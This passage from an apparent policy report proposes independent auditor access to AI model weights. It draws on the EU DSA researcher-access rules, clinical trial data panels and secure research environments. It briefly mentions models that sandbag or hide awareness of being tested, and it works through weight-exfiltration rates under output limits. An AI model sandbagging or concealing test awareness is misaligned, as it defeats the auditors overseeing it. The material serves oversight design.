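The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, and in October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were in breach. These cases take time, and the Commission fined X 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings in July 2024. Researchers whom a platform refuses may get no direct remedy, because the Commission looks for signs of systematic failure and doesn't give opinions on individual cases.

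Bruns reported in March 2026 that X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. The applications may have differed in quality, but such a large gap suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on the company's attitude. Article 40(4) avoids this problem by giving the decision to a public authority, but researchers face a long wait.

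The X decision shows that the Commission is willing to fine a large American company partly over researcher access, but it sets no precedent on non-public data, let alone model weights. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing Article 40(4) and says it will closely monitor whether platforms comply.

### Complaints from researchers and platforms

Researchers complain that they have to request private data without knowing what exists. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, call this an asymmetry of information. The delegated act is meant to correct it by requiring each platform to publish a catalogue of its data. Researchers can also request unlisted data. But according to Bruns, the catalogues published so far are underdeveloped and superficial.

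Funding is another obstacle. To win a grant, researchers often need to show that they already have the data, but without a grant they may lack the time and legal help to apply for the data. Most universities lack the big legal departments that large platforms have, and Pierri and colleagues, who took part in a pilot programme with the Commission and national authorities, also say that some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers.

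Platforms argued during the drafting that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Researchers reply that these companies regularly sell data. This is a good answer for some kinds of data, but a platform presumably doesn't sell its internal moderation guidelines. The objection about carelessness would be much stronger for model weights.

Some platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would rather run the tests themselves and have researchers only state the hypotheses. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election shows the danger. A later independent analysis found that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because the study did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithms while it was running.

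An auditor who runs programs on an AI company's machines faces a similar problem. The company might supply a model with different settings or extra safeguards, and the audit would then describe a system that nobody uses. Auditors who don't have custody of the weights therefore need a way to confirm which version of the model they tested.

Regulators have mostly responded to complaints with more guidance. The national authorities are preparing joint documents for applicants, and the Irish regulator encourages EU researchers to start with their home authority because it expects many applications. At a meeting in May 2026, the platforms said they were willing to cooperate, but this requires little of them until they receive a reasoned request.

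Goanta and Iamnitchi defend the strict vetting even though it worked against them. They argue that access to sensitive data about elections and fundamental rights should come with strict safeguards. The argument is at least as strong for model weights. But it doesn't justify slow decisions, because an authority with enough qualified staff can apply a demanding standard quickly.

### ChatGPT comes under Article 40

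On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must comply with the DSA's stricter rules for such services by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The classification is odd, but ChatGPT can search the web and the DSA has no category for large AI services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the coming months.

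Vetted researchers should therefore be able to apply for non-public data about ChatGPT. A team might ask for records of how ChatGPT answered questions about an election, or for the results of OpenAI's tests of a new search feature.

It is much less clear whether researchers could access the model's internals. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this gap by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. On a broad reading, weights are data because they are numbers the company stores.

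Activations are harder to fit into the law. If a researcher asked for activations that OpenAI had never recorded, OpenAI could object that it doesn't have them, and the delegated act accepts the non-existence of data as a possible justification. Requests for gradients or a fine-tuned test copy would also be difficult to defend, since OpenAI would have to compute something new.

Article 40 gives researchers a right to information a company holds, but most weight-level audits require a right to run computations. A law on access to weights should grant that right directly, as a good audit contract does. Otherwise, a company could comply with every request for existing records and still prevent the auditor from running any experiments.

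### What carries over to weights

Having a public authority decide on requests is the feature most worth copying. Transluce can appeal a refusal only within OpenAI, but under a procedure like Article 40(4), an outside authority would make the first decision and rule on the company's objections. For general-purpose models in the EU, the Commission's AI Office would be a natural choice, because it already supervises their developers and would handle requests regardless of where a company has its headquarters.

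The authority would need people who can tell whether a company's objection is sound. It could hire outside experts, as the delegated act allows, but a permanent technical staff would be safer than searching for an expert without conflicts of interest each time a dispute arises.

The duty to propose an alternative would also work well for AI audits. Suppose an auditor asks to export the activations from every layer of a model for a million prompts, and the company objects that this could reveal trade secrets and help someone reconstruct the weights. The company would then have to propose an alternative, such as running the auditor's probes on its own machines and releasing only their scores. The authority could compare the two proposals instead of choosing between full access and none.

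A company might offer more black-box tests instead of the access requested. Under Article 40 the alternative must be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose of the request, so the authority would have to judge whether the tests could answer the auditor's question. They might suffice for a fairness audit, but not for a study of whether the model recognises that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

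Fixed deadlines are useful, but these are too long for a model awaiting release. The authority could avoid much of the delay by vetting auditors separately from their requests. Article 40 grants researcher status for a single project, so an applicant must prove affiliation, independence and security each time. An authority for weights could approve an organisation, its named staff and its security measures in advance. It could then rule within days on what they may do with a particular model.

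The law should also set a consequence for when the authority misses its deadline. The delegated act allows the authority to extend the deadline if it gives reasons and sets a new date. Automatic approval would be reckless for requests concerning weights, but the law could send late cases to a more senior official and require the authority to publish the delay.

Catalogues would help auditors too. A company could list its models and saved checkpoints, the logs it keeps, and the operations its systems support. The authority would have to check these lists, since the platforms' catalogues suggest that companies will publish as little as they can. The existence of an unreleased model may be secret, so the full catalogue would have to go only to approved auditors.

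### What would have to change

The requirement that research concern systemic risks in the EU would exclude many important audits. The DSA's list of risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and the protection of minors. A hidden loyalty in a chatbot could plausibly threaten elections, but testing whether a model underperforms on purpose is research on the model rather than on its effects on EU users. The obligations also apply only to services with a large public audience, so they would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A law on access to weights should instead cover models based on their capabilities or training, as the AI Act's rules on systemic risk do.

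The rule on who may apply is also too narrow. Transluce might qualify as a research organisation, but Goodfire almost certainly would not. Accounting firms and most security companies would be ineligible. Limiting access to non-commercial researchers would exclude much of the expertise available for auditing frontier models, though the limit makes sense when the main fear is that someone will exploit users' data for profit.

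The delegated act's wording is a better starting point. It requires independence from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project", so a firm that makes money from auditing could still be eligible if it had no stake in the result. Because of ties like Goodfire's, the authority would also need to look at investors and prospective buyers.

The proportionality test would also have to work differently. If a researcher asks for every TikTok post from an election year, the authority can cut the request to ten hashtags over three months, and the smaller dataset may still answer the question. The authority couldn't trim a request for weights this way, because a model needs all of them to behave as it normally does. An auditor who received a random tenth would be unable to run the model.

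An authority can still limit what the auditor does with the weights. For example, it could approve recordings from two layers for 5,000 prompts, or fine-tuning one test copy that the company deletes when the audit ends. It could also restrict which results leave the company's machines and set an end date. These limits would serve the same purpose as the sample size in a request for platform data.

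The DSA also lets an authority have the data sent to the researchers. A leaked sample of posts may harm the people who wrote them, but nobody could use it to build a rival platform. Anyone who obtains a leaked copy of a model's weights, however, has a working model. For frontier models, the authority should therefore rule out sending the weights to the auditor from the start and decide only how the auditor will work on them where they are.

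## Independent review panels in clinical trial data sharing

Drug companies have let outsiders analyse patient-level data from their trials since 2013, mostly without being legally required to. By their latest counts, three platforms had approved nearly 2,000 requests, while EU authorities had yet to approve one for non-public platform data. On some of these platforms, the company lets an independent review panel, separate from the data holder, decide which requests to grant. An AI company could do the same by contract.

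### How companies came to share trial data

Patient-level data record what happened to each person in a trial, including doses, test scores and side effects. A journal article usually gives only totals and averages chosen by its authors. *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (Ross, 2024) cites research suggesting that about half of all trials are never published. The research also found that in 62% of trials, at least one primary outcome (the main measure of whether a treatment works) was changed, added or dropped.

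The British drug company GSK opened an online portal for data requests in May 2013. The year before, it had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for adolescents, a use regulators had never approved. Other companies joined the portal, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), in January 2014. Its panel approved 36 proposals in roughly the first year, according to *Data Sharing One Year Later* in Applied Clinical Trials. Johnson & Johnson instead gave Yale University's YODA Project authority to decide requests for its data. Vivli, a non-profit platform, now lists trials from 59 companies and institutions.

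The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, adopted Policy 0070 in 2014. Under this policy, the agency itself publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug.

| Design | Who decides | What the company can still do | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | Yale staff, with outside experts in doubtful cases | Decline to supply trials not yet on the platform | Patient-level data, normally on a locked system |
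| CSDR | A panel run by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity | Screen requests first, and decline unlisted trials | Patient-level data on a locked system |
| Vivli | Varies, because each company sets its own requirements | Refuse on any ground in its policy | Patient-level data on a locked system, or as a download with permission |
| Policy 0070 | The EMA | Propose redactions | Reports that anyone can read, without the patient-level datasets |

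### One request from proposal to publication

The guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026) sets out what a university team would have to do if, for example, it wanted to check Johnson & Johnson's published results for a schizophrenia drug.

YODA requires the lead researcher to work for an institution that can oversee research and sign contracts for its staff. The team submits a proposal naming the trials it needs, the outcomes it will examine and the statistical methods it will use. Each key member completes a conflict-of-interest form and training on the data use agreement. YODA accepts projects that aim to confirm earlier results, but not ones that serve a lawsuit or a commercial interest.

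YODA's staff then check that the proposal has a clear scientific purpose and that the data could answer the question. If they can't judge its merit, they bring in experts with no ties to YODA or Johnson & Johnson, and consult a steering committee. Johnson & Johnson checks whether anyone it works with is already doing similar research. An overlap doesn't block the request, but it may lead the two groups to coordinate. YODA publishes the proposal, its decision and a summary of the company's assessment.

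CSDR has a more formal panel. Under its *Review of Requests*, the company first checks the request and must give a reason if it declines. The panel then considers the proposal's relevance to medicine, methods, and publication plan, along with any conflicts of interest and how the team will manage them.

After approval, the team's university signs the data use agreement, which lasts a year and can be renewed. The team normally works on a remote platform where it can run statistical software but not download the data. YODA considers sending data elsewhere only after trying every way of doing the research on the platform. When the project ends, the team must destroy any local copies and prove it within 30 days, though it can consult the data for five more years to answer questions about its paper.

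CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* also requires researchers to publish in a scientific journal within a year of finishing the analysis, and to tell the company and regulators about any safety concern as soon as they identify it. An audit contract should include the same reporting duty, because an auditor who discovers a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to wait for permission to tell a regulator.

### Who can refuse, and on what grounds

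Ross reports that YODA had rejected only two of 385 requests by April 2024, usually because the data were unavailable or could not be adequately anonymised. The refusal rate is low partly because Johnson & Johnson has already agreed to share the trials on the platform. For other trials, the company decides whether it can legally and practically supply the data.

This earlier decision matters because a panel's independence is less valuable if the owner decides which requests it reviews. According to CSDR's figures, by September 2022 researchers had asked companies about nearly 1,800 trials that were not on the site, and the companies had turned down more than 1,000 of them without the panel seeing the requests.

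Vivli gives companies the most discretion. Its *Reasons for Denial* (2026) lists the company, the research proposal and the ground for each refusal. Many of the grounds are reasonable, such as a promise to patients about how the company would use their data, or a trial that never collected the information requested. Others protect the company. "Competes with the data contributor/sponsor's publication plan" is the listed ground for 25 refusals, and a conflict of interest and competitive risk for 15.

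Companies can also refuse the same project for different reasons. In one case, researchers proposed to study why some patients respond better than others to antidepressants or placebos. Pfizer withheld data from 16 trials, classing the request as out of scope and its aim as commercial or litigious. GSK withheld data from nine because the request competed with its own publication plans. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a single panel would at least have had to decide what the project's aim was.

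Data holders can refuse an unwelcome check by saying it lacks scientific merit. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a research team's attempt to reanalyse trials that had supported drug approvals. Pfizer first appeared not to have the data for one trial, then refused access, saying the team's approach lacked enough merit. A reanalysis is unoriginal by design, so a panel that rewards novelty will undervalue it. YODA's rules avoid this problem by listing confirmation of earlier research as an eligible purpose.

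### Approvals, delays and publications

| Platform | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or abandoned | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA, April 2024 | 385 | 368 | 2 | 11 | 215 by January 2026 |
| CSDR, April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 117, including some told to resubmit | 151 before a panel ruling | 129 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 | 865 | 646 |

Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) gives a more recent YODA total of 431 approvals by January 2025. The CSDR figures come from the site's *Metrics* (2024). The Vivli figures come from the platform's own count (Vivli, 2026), which uses overlapping categories.

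The approval rates range from 96% at YODA to 47% at Vivli, but they aren't a fair ranking of openness. YODA deals mainly with one willing company and helps applicants revise their proposals. About a quarter of applicants had to clarify the science before approval. At Vivli, researchers withdrew three times as many requests as companies refused. Some researchers may have lost interest or funding, and others may have given up because the process was slow or discouraging. A panel that reviews requests for access to model weights should record why applicants withdraw, since a company could keep its refusal rate low by delaying or discouraging applicants until they withdraw.

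YODA aims to decide within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement. For CSDR proposals from 2021, the company's checks took two months on average, the panel's review one month, the agreement 1.4 months and data preparation 0.7 months. The total time was recorded for only four proposals, too few to say much about it, and averaged 5.5 months. The panel does not seem to have been the main cause of delay.

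Individual teams can wait much longer. The team that tried to reanalyse drug approval trials asked YODA for data from three trials in May 2020. YODA told the team in March 2021 that the data were ready to request, and the team received them that October, 17 months after first asking. Lawyers at the team's own institution were also slow to approve data agreements. A standard contract would save both sides time, and CSDR says that accepting its standard agreement greatly shortens this stage.

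Approved projects often go unpublished. CSDR had 384 signed agreements and 129 published projects by April 2024, though some of the other teams were still working. Ross told Clinical Leader that many early YODA users treated the data as an extra project and never finished the analysis. YODA now reviews each project annually to check whether the researchers are still working on it and need access.

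Vivli and CSDR don't separate attempts to check original results from new research questions in their overall figures. Ross says that replications through YODA have supported the original studies, but doesn't say how many there were. A 2014 review in JAMA by Ebrahim and colleagues found only 37 published reanalyses of randomised trials, just five of them by entirely independent authors. Thirteen of the 37 led to a different interpretation from the original paper's. Reanalysts probably choose trials they already doubt, so this doesn't mean that a third of all trials are wrong. The small number of independent reanalyses suggests that making data available leads to few independent checks unless somebody also has the time and money to do them.

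### The reanalysis of Study 329

The best-known check concerned the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, later part of GSK, tested it on adolescents with major depression in a trial called Study 329. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 journal article on the trial concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

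In 2013 a group of researchers began a project to publish abandoned trials and correct misleading reports of others. They asked GSK whether it would correct the article on Study 329, but GSK denied that the article was misleading and showed no intention of correcting it. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) therefore reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, following the company's original protocol.

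The protocol had two primary outcomes, the change in a depression score over eight weeks and the share of patients who improved enough to count as responders. The score fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference between paroxetine and placebo was below the protocol's four-point threshold for a difference that would matter to patients, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The responder rates did not differ significantly either.

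These figures matched the company's internal report. The 2001 article had reached a different conclusion by relying on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. They were the only outcomes it reported as statistically significant. GSK said an analysis plan had added them before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The team repeatedly asked for that plan but never received it.

The harms looked worse at each step closer to the original records:

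| | 2001 article | Company's internal report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events on paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour on paroxetine (of 93) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour on placebo (of 87) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The company's coding system classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The article also left out side effects that affected 5% of patients or fewer, and combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group.

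The finding on efficacy is firmer than the exact count of harms. Counting suicidal behaviour requires judging ambiguous records, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other choices would give different figures. They also included events from the period when patients were coming off the drugs, which the company had counted separately. They coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and published their working so that others could check it.

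Two members of the team had worked against drug companies in legal cases over antidepressants. One was an expert witness against GSK, and a law firm had paid the other to analyse documents from a class action over Study 329. A panel applying a strict rule against litigious aims might have rejected this team, even though the team found a serious error. People willing to spend years checking a company's claims often have a quarrel with the company. It is safer to make them disclose the quarrel and commit to a method in advance, as this team did, than to exclude them.

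The correction has had less effect on the original article than one might expect. The journal did not add an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, until 2025. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction because the lawyer who filed it had not shown that a journal article was a consumer product under the law cited in the suit. The journal's own investigation was still open when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported the ruling.

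### What the access conditions cost the team

GSK approved the team's analysis plan in December 2013, about five weeks after receiving it. The team then had to negotiate for the case report forms, in which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. GSK eventually provided about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop.

The researchers called this system the "periscope". It showed one page of the forms at a time, and they could not print, annotate or sort the pages. Effectively only one person could do the job. Examining 93 of the 275 forms took about a thousand hours. The researchers chose these 93 mainly because the patients had left the trial early. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, with no obvious pattern.

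The third of the forms that the team reviewed contained 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the company's internal listings, and the team might have found more in the rest. While the work was under way, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained publicly about the company's remote desktop interface in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*. Shannon (2014), GSK's chief medical officer, replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* that he was sorry they had difficulty and that the company had built the system because it believed wider access would advance medical science.

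GSK had a legitimate reason to restrict copying, since the forms described teenagers' mental health. But a searchable viewer that saved notes internally would have protected the patients equally well. The system's design limited this investigation more than the decision to grant access did. A company can approve an auditor's request in good faith and still provide tools so poor that the auditor leaves most of the evidence unread.

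Anonymisation can be another obstacle. GSK warns on Vivli's *Our Members* page that the changes it makes to data to protect patients may prevent researchers from fully replicating its results. If a reanalysis disagrees with the original, the researchers may be unable to tell whether the company made a mistake or the altered data caused the difference.

### Policy 0070 and the PTC ruling

Le Noury and colleagues concluded that GSK's internal report would have been enough to check whether paroxetine worked. The report was already public because GSK had agreed to release it in settling a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. The EMA's Policy 0070 makes reports of this kind available without a lawsuit. Nobody needs a panel's approval to read them, and a company that wants to black out a passage has to persuade the EMA that the passage is commercially confidential.

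The EMA planned to add patient-level data in a second phase of the policy, but has not done so. It also suspended most publication in December 2018, when its move from London to Amsterdam left it short of staff, and resumed in September 2023, starting with new active substances.

The leading court case on whether such reports are secret arose under the EU's general law on public access to documents. In 2015 another drug company asked the EMA for the report of a trial of Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA decided to release most of it, but to remove details such as batch numbers, discussions with the US regulator and dates that might identify patients. PTC sued, arguing that the whole report should be presumed confidential and that releasing it would help competitors get their own products approved.

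The EU's General Court ruled against PTC in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in January 2020, against the recommendation of one of its advocates general. Under these rulings, no general presumption of confidentiality applies to trial reports. A company must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain how releasing them would harm its commercial interests in a way that is reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. PTC had objected to the release as a whole without making that case.

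PTC still kept the report from its competitor for more than four years, because the General Court's president had suspended its release during the case. A delay that long would make most audit reports on AI models obsolete.

The ruling helps most with documents about a model, such as a company's internal safety tests. A company would struggle to show that every page of a 200-page test report is a trade secret, but it would have no trouble showing that the weights are. Even for documents, the AI Office might be able to refuse public requests more easily than the EMA, because EU courts do presume confidentiality for files in some investigations, such as competition cases.

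### What a panel for weights would need

YODA's most useful lesson is that a company can bind itself to an outside decision without a law requiring it. An AI company could agree to let a panel rule on auditors' requests and to carry out any operation the panel approves. The agreement would need a fixed term, because companies can change platforms. GSK started the portal that became CSDR but has sent all new requests to Vivli since 2023 (GSK, 2025). Nothing suggests GSK switched to avoid the panel, but an AI company that disliked a ruling could switch for that reason.

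The agreement should also cover models used only inside the company. Otherwise the company could keep its most worrying model off the list, and the panel could not rule on access to it.

Trial data panels mainly judge whether a proposal is good science and whether the applicants can carry it out. A panel reviewing access to model weights would also have to judge whether the requested outputs would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model, or whether fine-tuning would produce a dangerous test copy. It would therefore need security engineers as well as interpretability researchers. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies or hope to, so the panel should apply CSDR's conflict-of-interest rules to its own members as well as to applicants.

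The trial platforms' good safety record is only weak evidence that sharing weights would be safe. Ross reports no breaches of patient privacy at YODA, no false safety scares that disrupted care, and no use of the data for commercial purposes or lawsuits. But YODA removes patients' identities before anyone sees the data, which limits the damage from a leak. A company can't make weights harmless in a similar way without changing the model under audit.

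Speed also matters more for model weights than for trial data. Study 329 was worth reanalysing 14 years after its publication, because doctors were still prescribing the drug and the patients' records had not changed. Auditors of an unreleased AI model may have only days, so even CSDR's one-month panel review would be too slow. A panel for model weights could approve a list of routine operations in advance, such as recording activations from a few layers, and keep a small group on call to rule on unusual requests within two or three days.

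A slower review would still suit one important kind of audit, in which an independent team checks after a release whether the company's published safety report fairly described its tests, as Le Noury and colleagues did for Study 329. The team would ask for the original test plan, look for measures that the company added or dropped, and rerun a sample of tests on the saved model. The findings would matter even after the company had replaced the model, because customers and regulators will use its reports to judge the next one. The company would have to keep the old weights, test plans and transcripts for a set number of years.

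The rules should list checking a company's claims as a valid purpose, so that nobody can reject an audit for lack of originality. Nor should anyone be able to refuse a request because of the company's publication plans. If a request poses a competitive risk, the panel should first ask whether supervision or narrower outputs would reduce the risk, much as the EU platform procedure requires for trade secrets.

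The panel's authority should continue until the audit ends. Study 329's reanalysts had permission to see the data, but no independent body could order GSK to find the missing pages or improve the viewer. An auditor who receives an incomplete log or a system too slow to run the approved tests should be able to return to the panel, which could order the company to fix the problem and extend the auditor's time.

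## Secure environments where auditors work on weights without taking them away

After a panel or an authority approves an audit, somebody has to provide a place to do it. The design of that place depends on which thieves it has to withstand and how much data has to leave it. The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that sees them can train its next model to pass them.

### Who might steal the weights

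*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on weight theft. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from phishing to bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels by the type of attacker each should usually stop. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

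| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that would affect an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by approved staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, no personal devices near the machines |
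| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision for everyone |

Auditors become a concern at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, because an auditor with access counts as an insider, as does anyone who steals the auditor's password. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, up to 50 work freely with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 20 copy them. A team of six auditors would fit within the first two limits and would not need to make copies.

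SL3 also bars third-party services from the weights, and requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the company. These rules, like California's duty to secure weights, are a weak reason for a company to refuse auditors who work on its own machines.

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore reflect informed opinion rather than measured performance. They are still useful for checking that the rules for auditors match those for everyone else, since a highly secured room for a few auditors adds little security if hundreds of employees can reach the weights from their desks.

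### The auditor as a target

Thieves may find it easier to attack the auditor than the AI company. The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 show how this can happen.

According to METR (2026), the first incident began in March, when a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to its AI provider's service, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing power and because the provider had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

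The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR keeps unreleased models, hidden chains of thought and company secrets behind internal barriers, which limited the damage. In February, METR had described strict controls on its own computers, including a list of permitted applications and central monitoring of logs, but a personal server was outside most of those controls.

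In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to phish staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached private data.

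METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It deserves credit for publishing the details, and other auditors may have kept worse incidents quiet. But if the exposed system had held a frontier model's weights, the same mistake could have been irreversible. Small organisations will make mistakes like these, so it is safer if they never hold such weights.

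### The Five Safes and OpenSAFELY

National statistics offices have long dealt with a milder version of this problem, because they hold tax, census and health records that researchers need but must not take away. In the early 2000s, Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a framework for such access, now called the Five Safes, which data centres in many countries have adopted.

| Rule | In a statistics centre | For model weights |
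|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The research has a public benefit and needs these records | The audit question needs this level of access |
| Safe people | Researchers have training and have signed the terms of use | The company or an authority has vetted each auditor by name |
| Safe data | Staff have removed names and other identifying details | No equivalent, because altering the weights changes the model |
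| Safe settings | Researchers work on a system that prevents copying | Auditors work on a machine that prevents copying |
| Safe outputs | Staff check that results don't reveal facts about individuals | Somebody checks that results don't reveal the weights or other secrets |

An economist who wants to study wages, for example, takes a course, becomes accredited and gets the project approved. The economist then analyses the records on a system with no internet connection and asks for the results. Staff check the results before releasing them, looking for problems such as a table cell that describes only two people.

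The rules are applied together, so a centre can accept more detailed data if the setting is stricter. Auditors of model weights have to work with the most sensitive version of the data, so all the protection must come from the other four rules.

OpenSAFELY, which a team led from the University of Oxford built in 2020 to study COVID-19, keeps researchers further from the data. Researchers write code using dummy records with the same structure as the health records of patients in England. The platform runs the code where the real records are stored, and checkers review the summary tables and charts before researchers can take them away. A public log shows what code has run.

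Under one proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. This works well when the auditor knows in advance what to measure, such as how a finished probe scores on 10,000 prompts. It works less well for exploratory research, where auditors choose each experiment based on the last result. If a checker had to approve every step, auditors might complete only a few dozen experiments in a four-month audit. It is better to let auditors see results freely inside the secure research environment and to check only what leaves it.

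OpenSAFELY's public log would also need to change. Publishing the code discourages people from misusing patients' records, but publishing an auditor's tests would help companies prepare for them. The log could stay private until the auditor retires the tests.

### How much data can leave

An output limit is a cap on how much data can leave a secure research environment in a given time. It limits theft by any method that sends data out through the capped connection. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. Anthropic already uses output limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

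Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte activations per token. Suppose also that the auditors' machine can release 100 MB a day.

| What the auditor or thief wants to take out | Calculation | Size | Time at 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 trillion × 1 byte | 1 TB | 10,000 days |
| A compressed copy at 4 bits per weight | 1 trillion × ½ byte | 500 GB | 5,000 days |
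| Activations for one token | 16,384 × 100 × 2 bytes | 3.3 MB | 47 minutes |
| Activations for a million tokens | 3.3 MB × 1 million | 3.3 TB | about 33,000 days |
| A dictionary of a million features for one layer | 2 × 16,384 × 1 million × 2 bytes | about 65 GB | about 655 days |
| A probe for one layer | 16,385 × 2 bytes | 33 KB | under a minute |
| A probe's scores for a million prompts | 1 million × 4 bytes | 4 MB | about an hour |

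At this rate, a thief would need 27 years to take the full weights, which would probably be worthless by then. But an auditor could export activations for only about 30 tokens a day, roughly one long sentence. Activations for a million tokens take up more than three times as much space as the weights, so a limit high enough to let them out would also let the weights out. Auditors therefore have to analyze the activations inside the secure environment.

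The auditor's own tools may also have to stay inside. The dictionary in the table is a sparse autoencoder, which stores two lists of 16,384 numbers for each feature, one to detect it and one to reconstruct the activations from it. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, and the auditor may want to keep it for later work on the same model. The agreement should say whether the company will store such tools, for how long, and who else may use them. Smaller tools such as probes can leave easily.

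The first row of the table makes the limit look safer than it is. RAND advises assuming that thieves need only 4 bits per weight and that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. It suggests treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. The model in the example would then have an effective size of 100 GB, which a thief could take in 1,000 days, or less than three years. RAND's example of a safe rate is under 1% of the weights a year. That limit is 27 MB a day for the full terabyte and less than 3 MB a day for the effective size.

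Individual quotas are useful for dividing the allowance, but the machine should also enforce a limit on everyone's combined output. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could release 600 GB in a year, which is more than the size of the 4-bit copy in the table.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. For an audit, the harm depends mostly on where the analysis takes place. A limit of a few megabytes a day is ample for scores, graphs and notes, provided the auditor has enough computing power and storage inside the secure environment.

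Output limits do little to protect know-how, because auditors can remember it after they leave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that even a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it.

### Company premises and remote interfaces

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not yet feasible. By late 2026, METR was working in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI had agreed to host several teams.

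An isolated room on the company's premises offers the most flexibility for work on the weights. In RAND's version, the computers have no outside connection, and guards stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out. People inside can run any code on the weights and see as much output as they like. They can leave only with what they remember or write down, so there must be an approved process for releasing results. RAND considers such rooms promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale.

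Isolation also cuts auditors off from their usual tools. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to get through the material, and a team in an isolated room could not use an AI service over the internet. It could use the company's own model, but that might be the model under audit. An open model would avoid this conflict. The company would need to install it before the audit begins, along with the auditor's software, and provide enough processors to run everything.

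On-site work can involve less isolation than this. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, escorts and document rooms. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary is a poor substitute when the auditor is looking for something the company may have missed, because the AI system may leave it out too.

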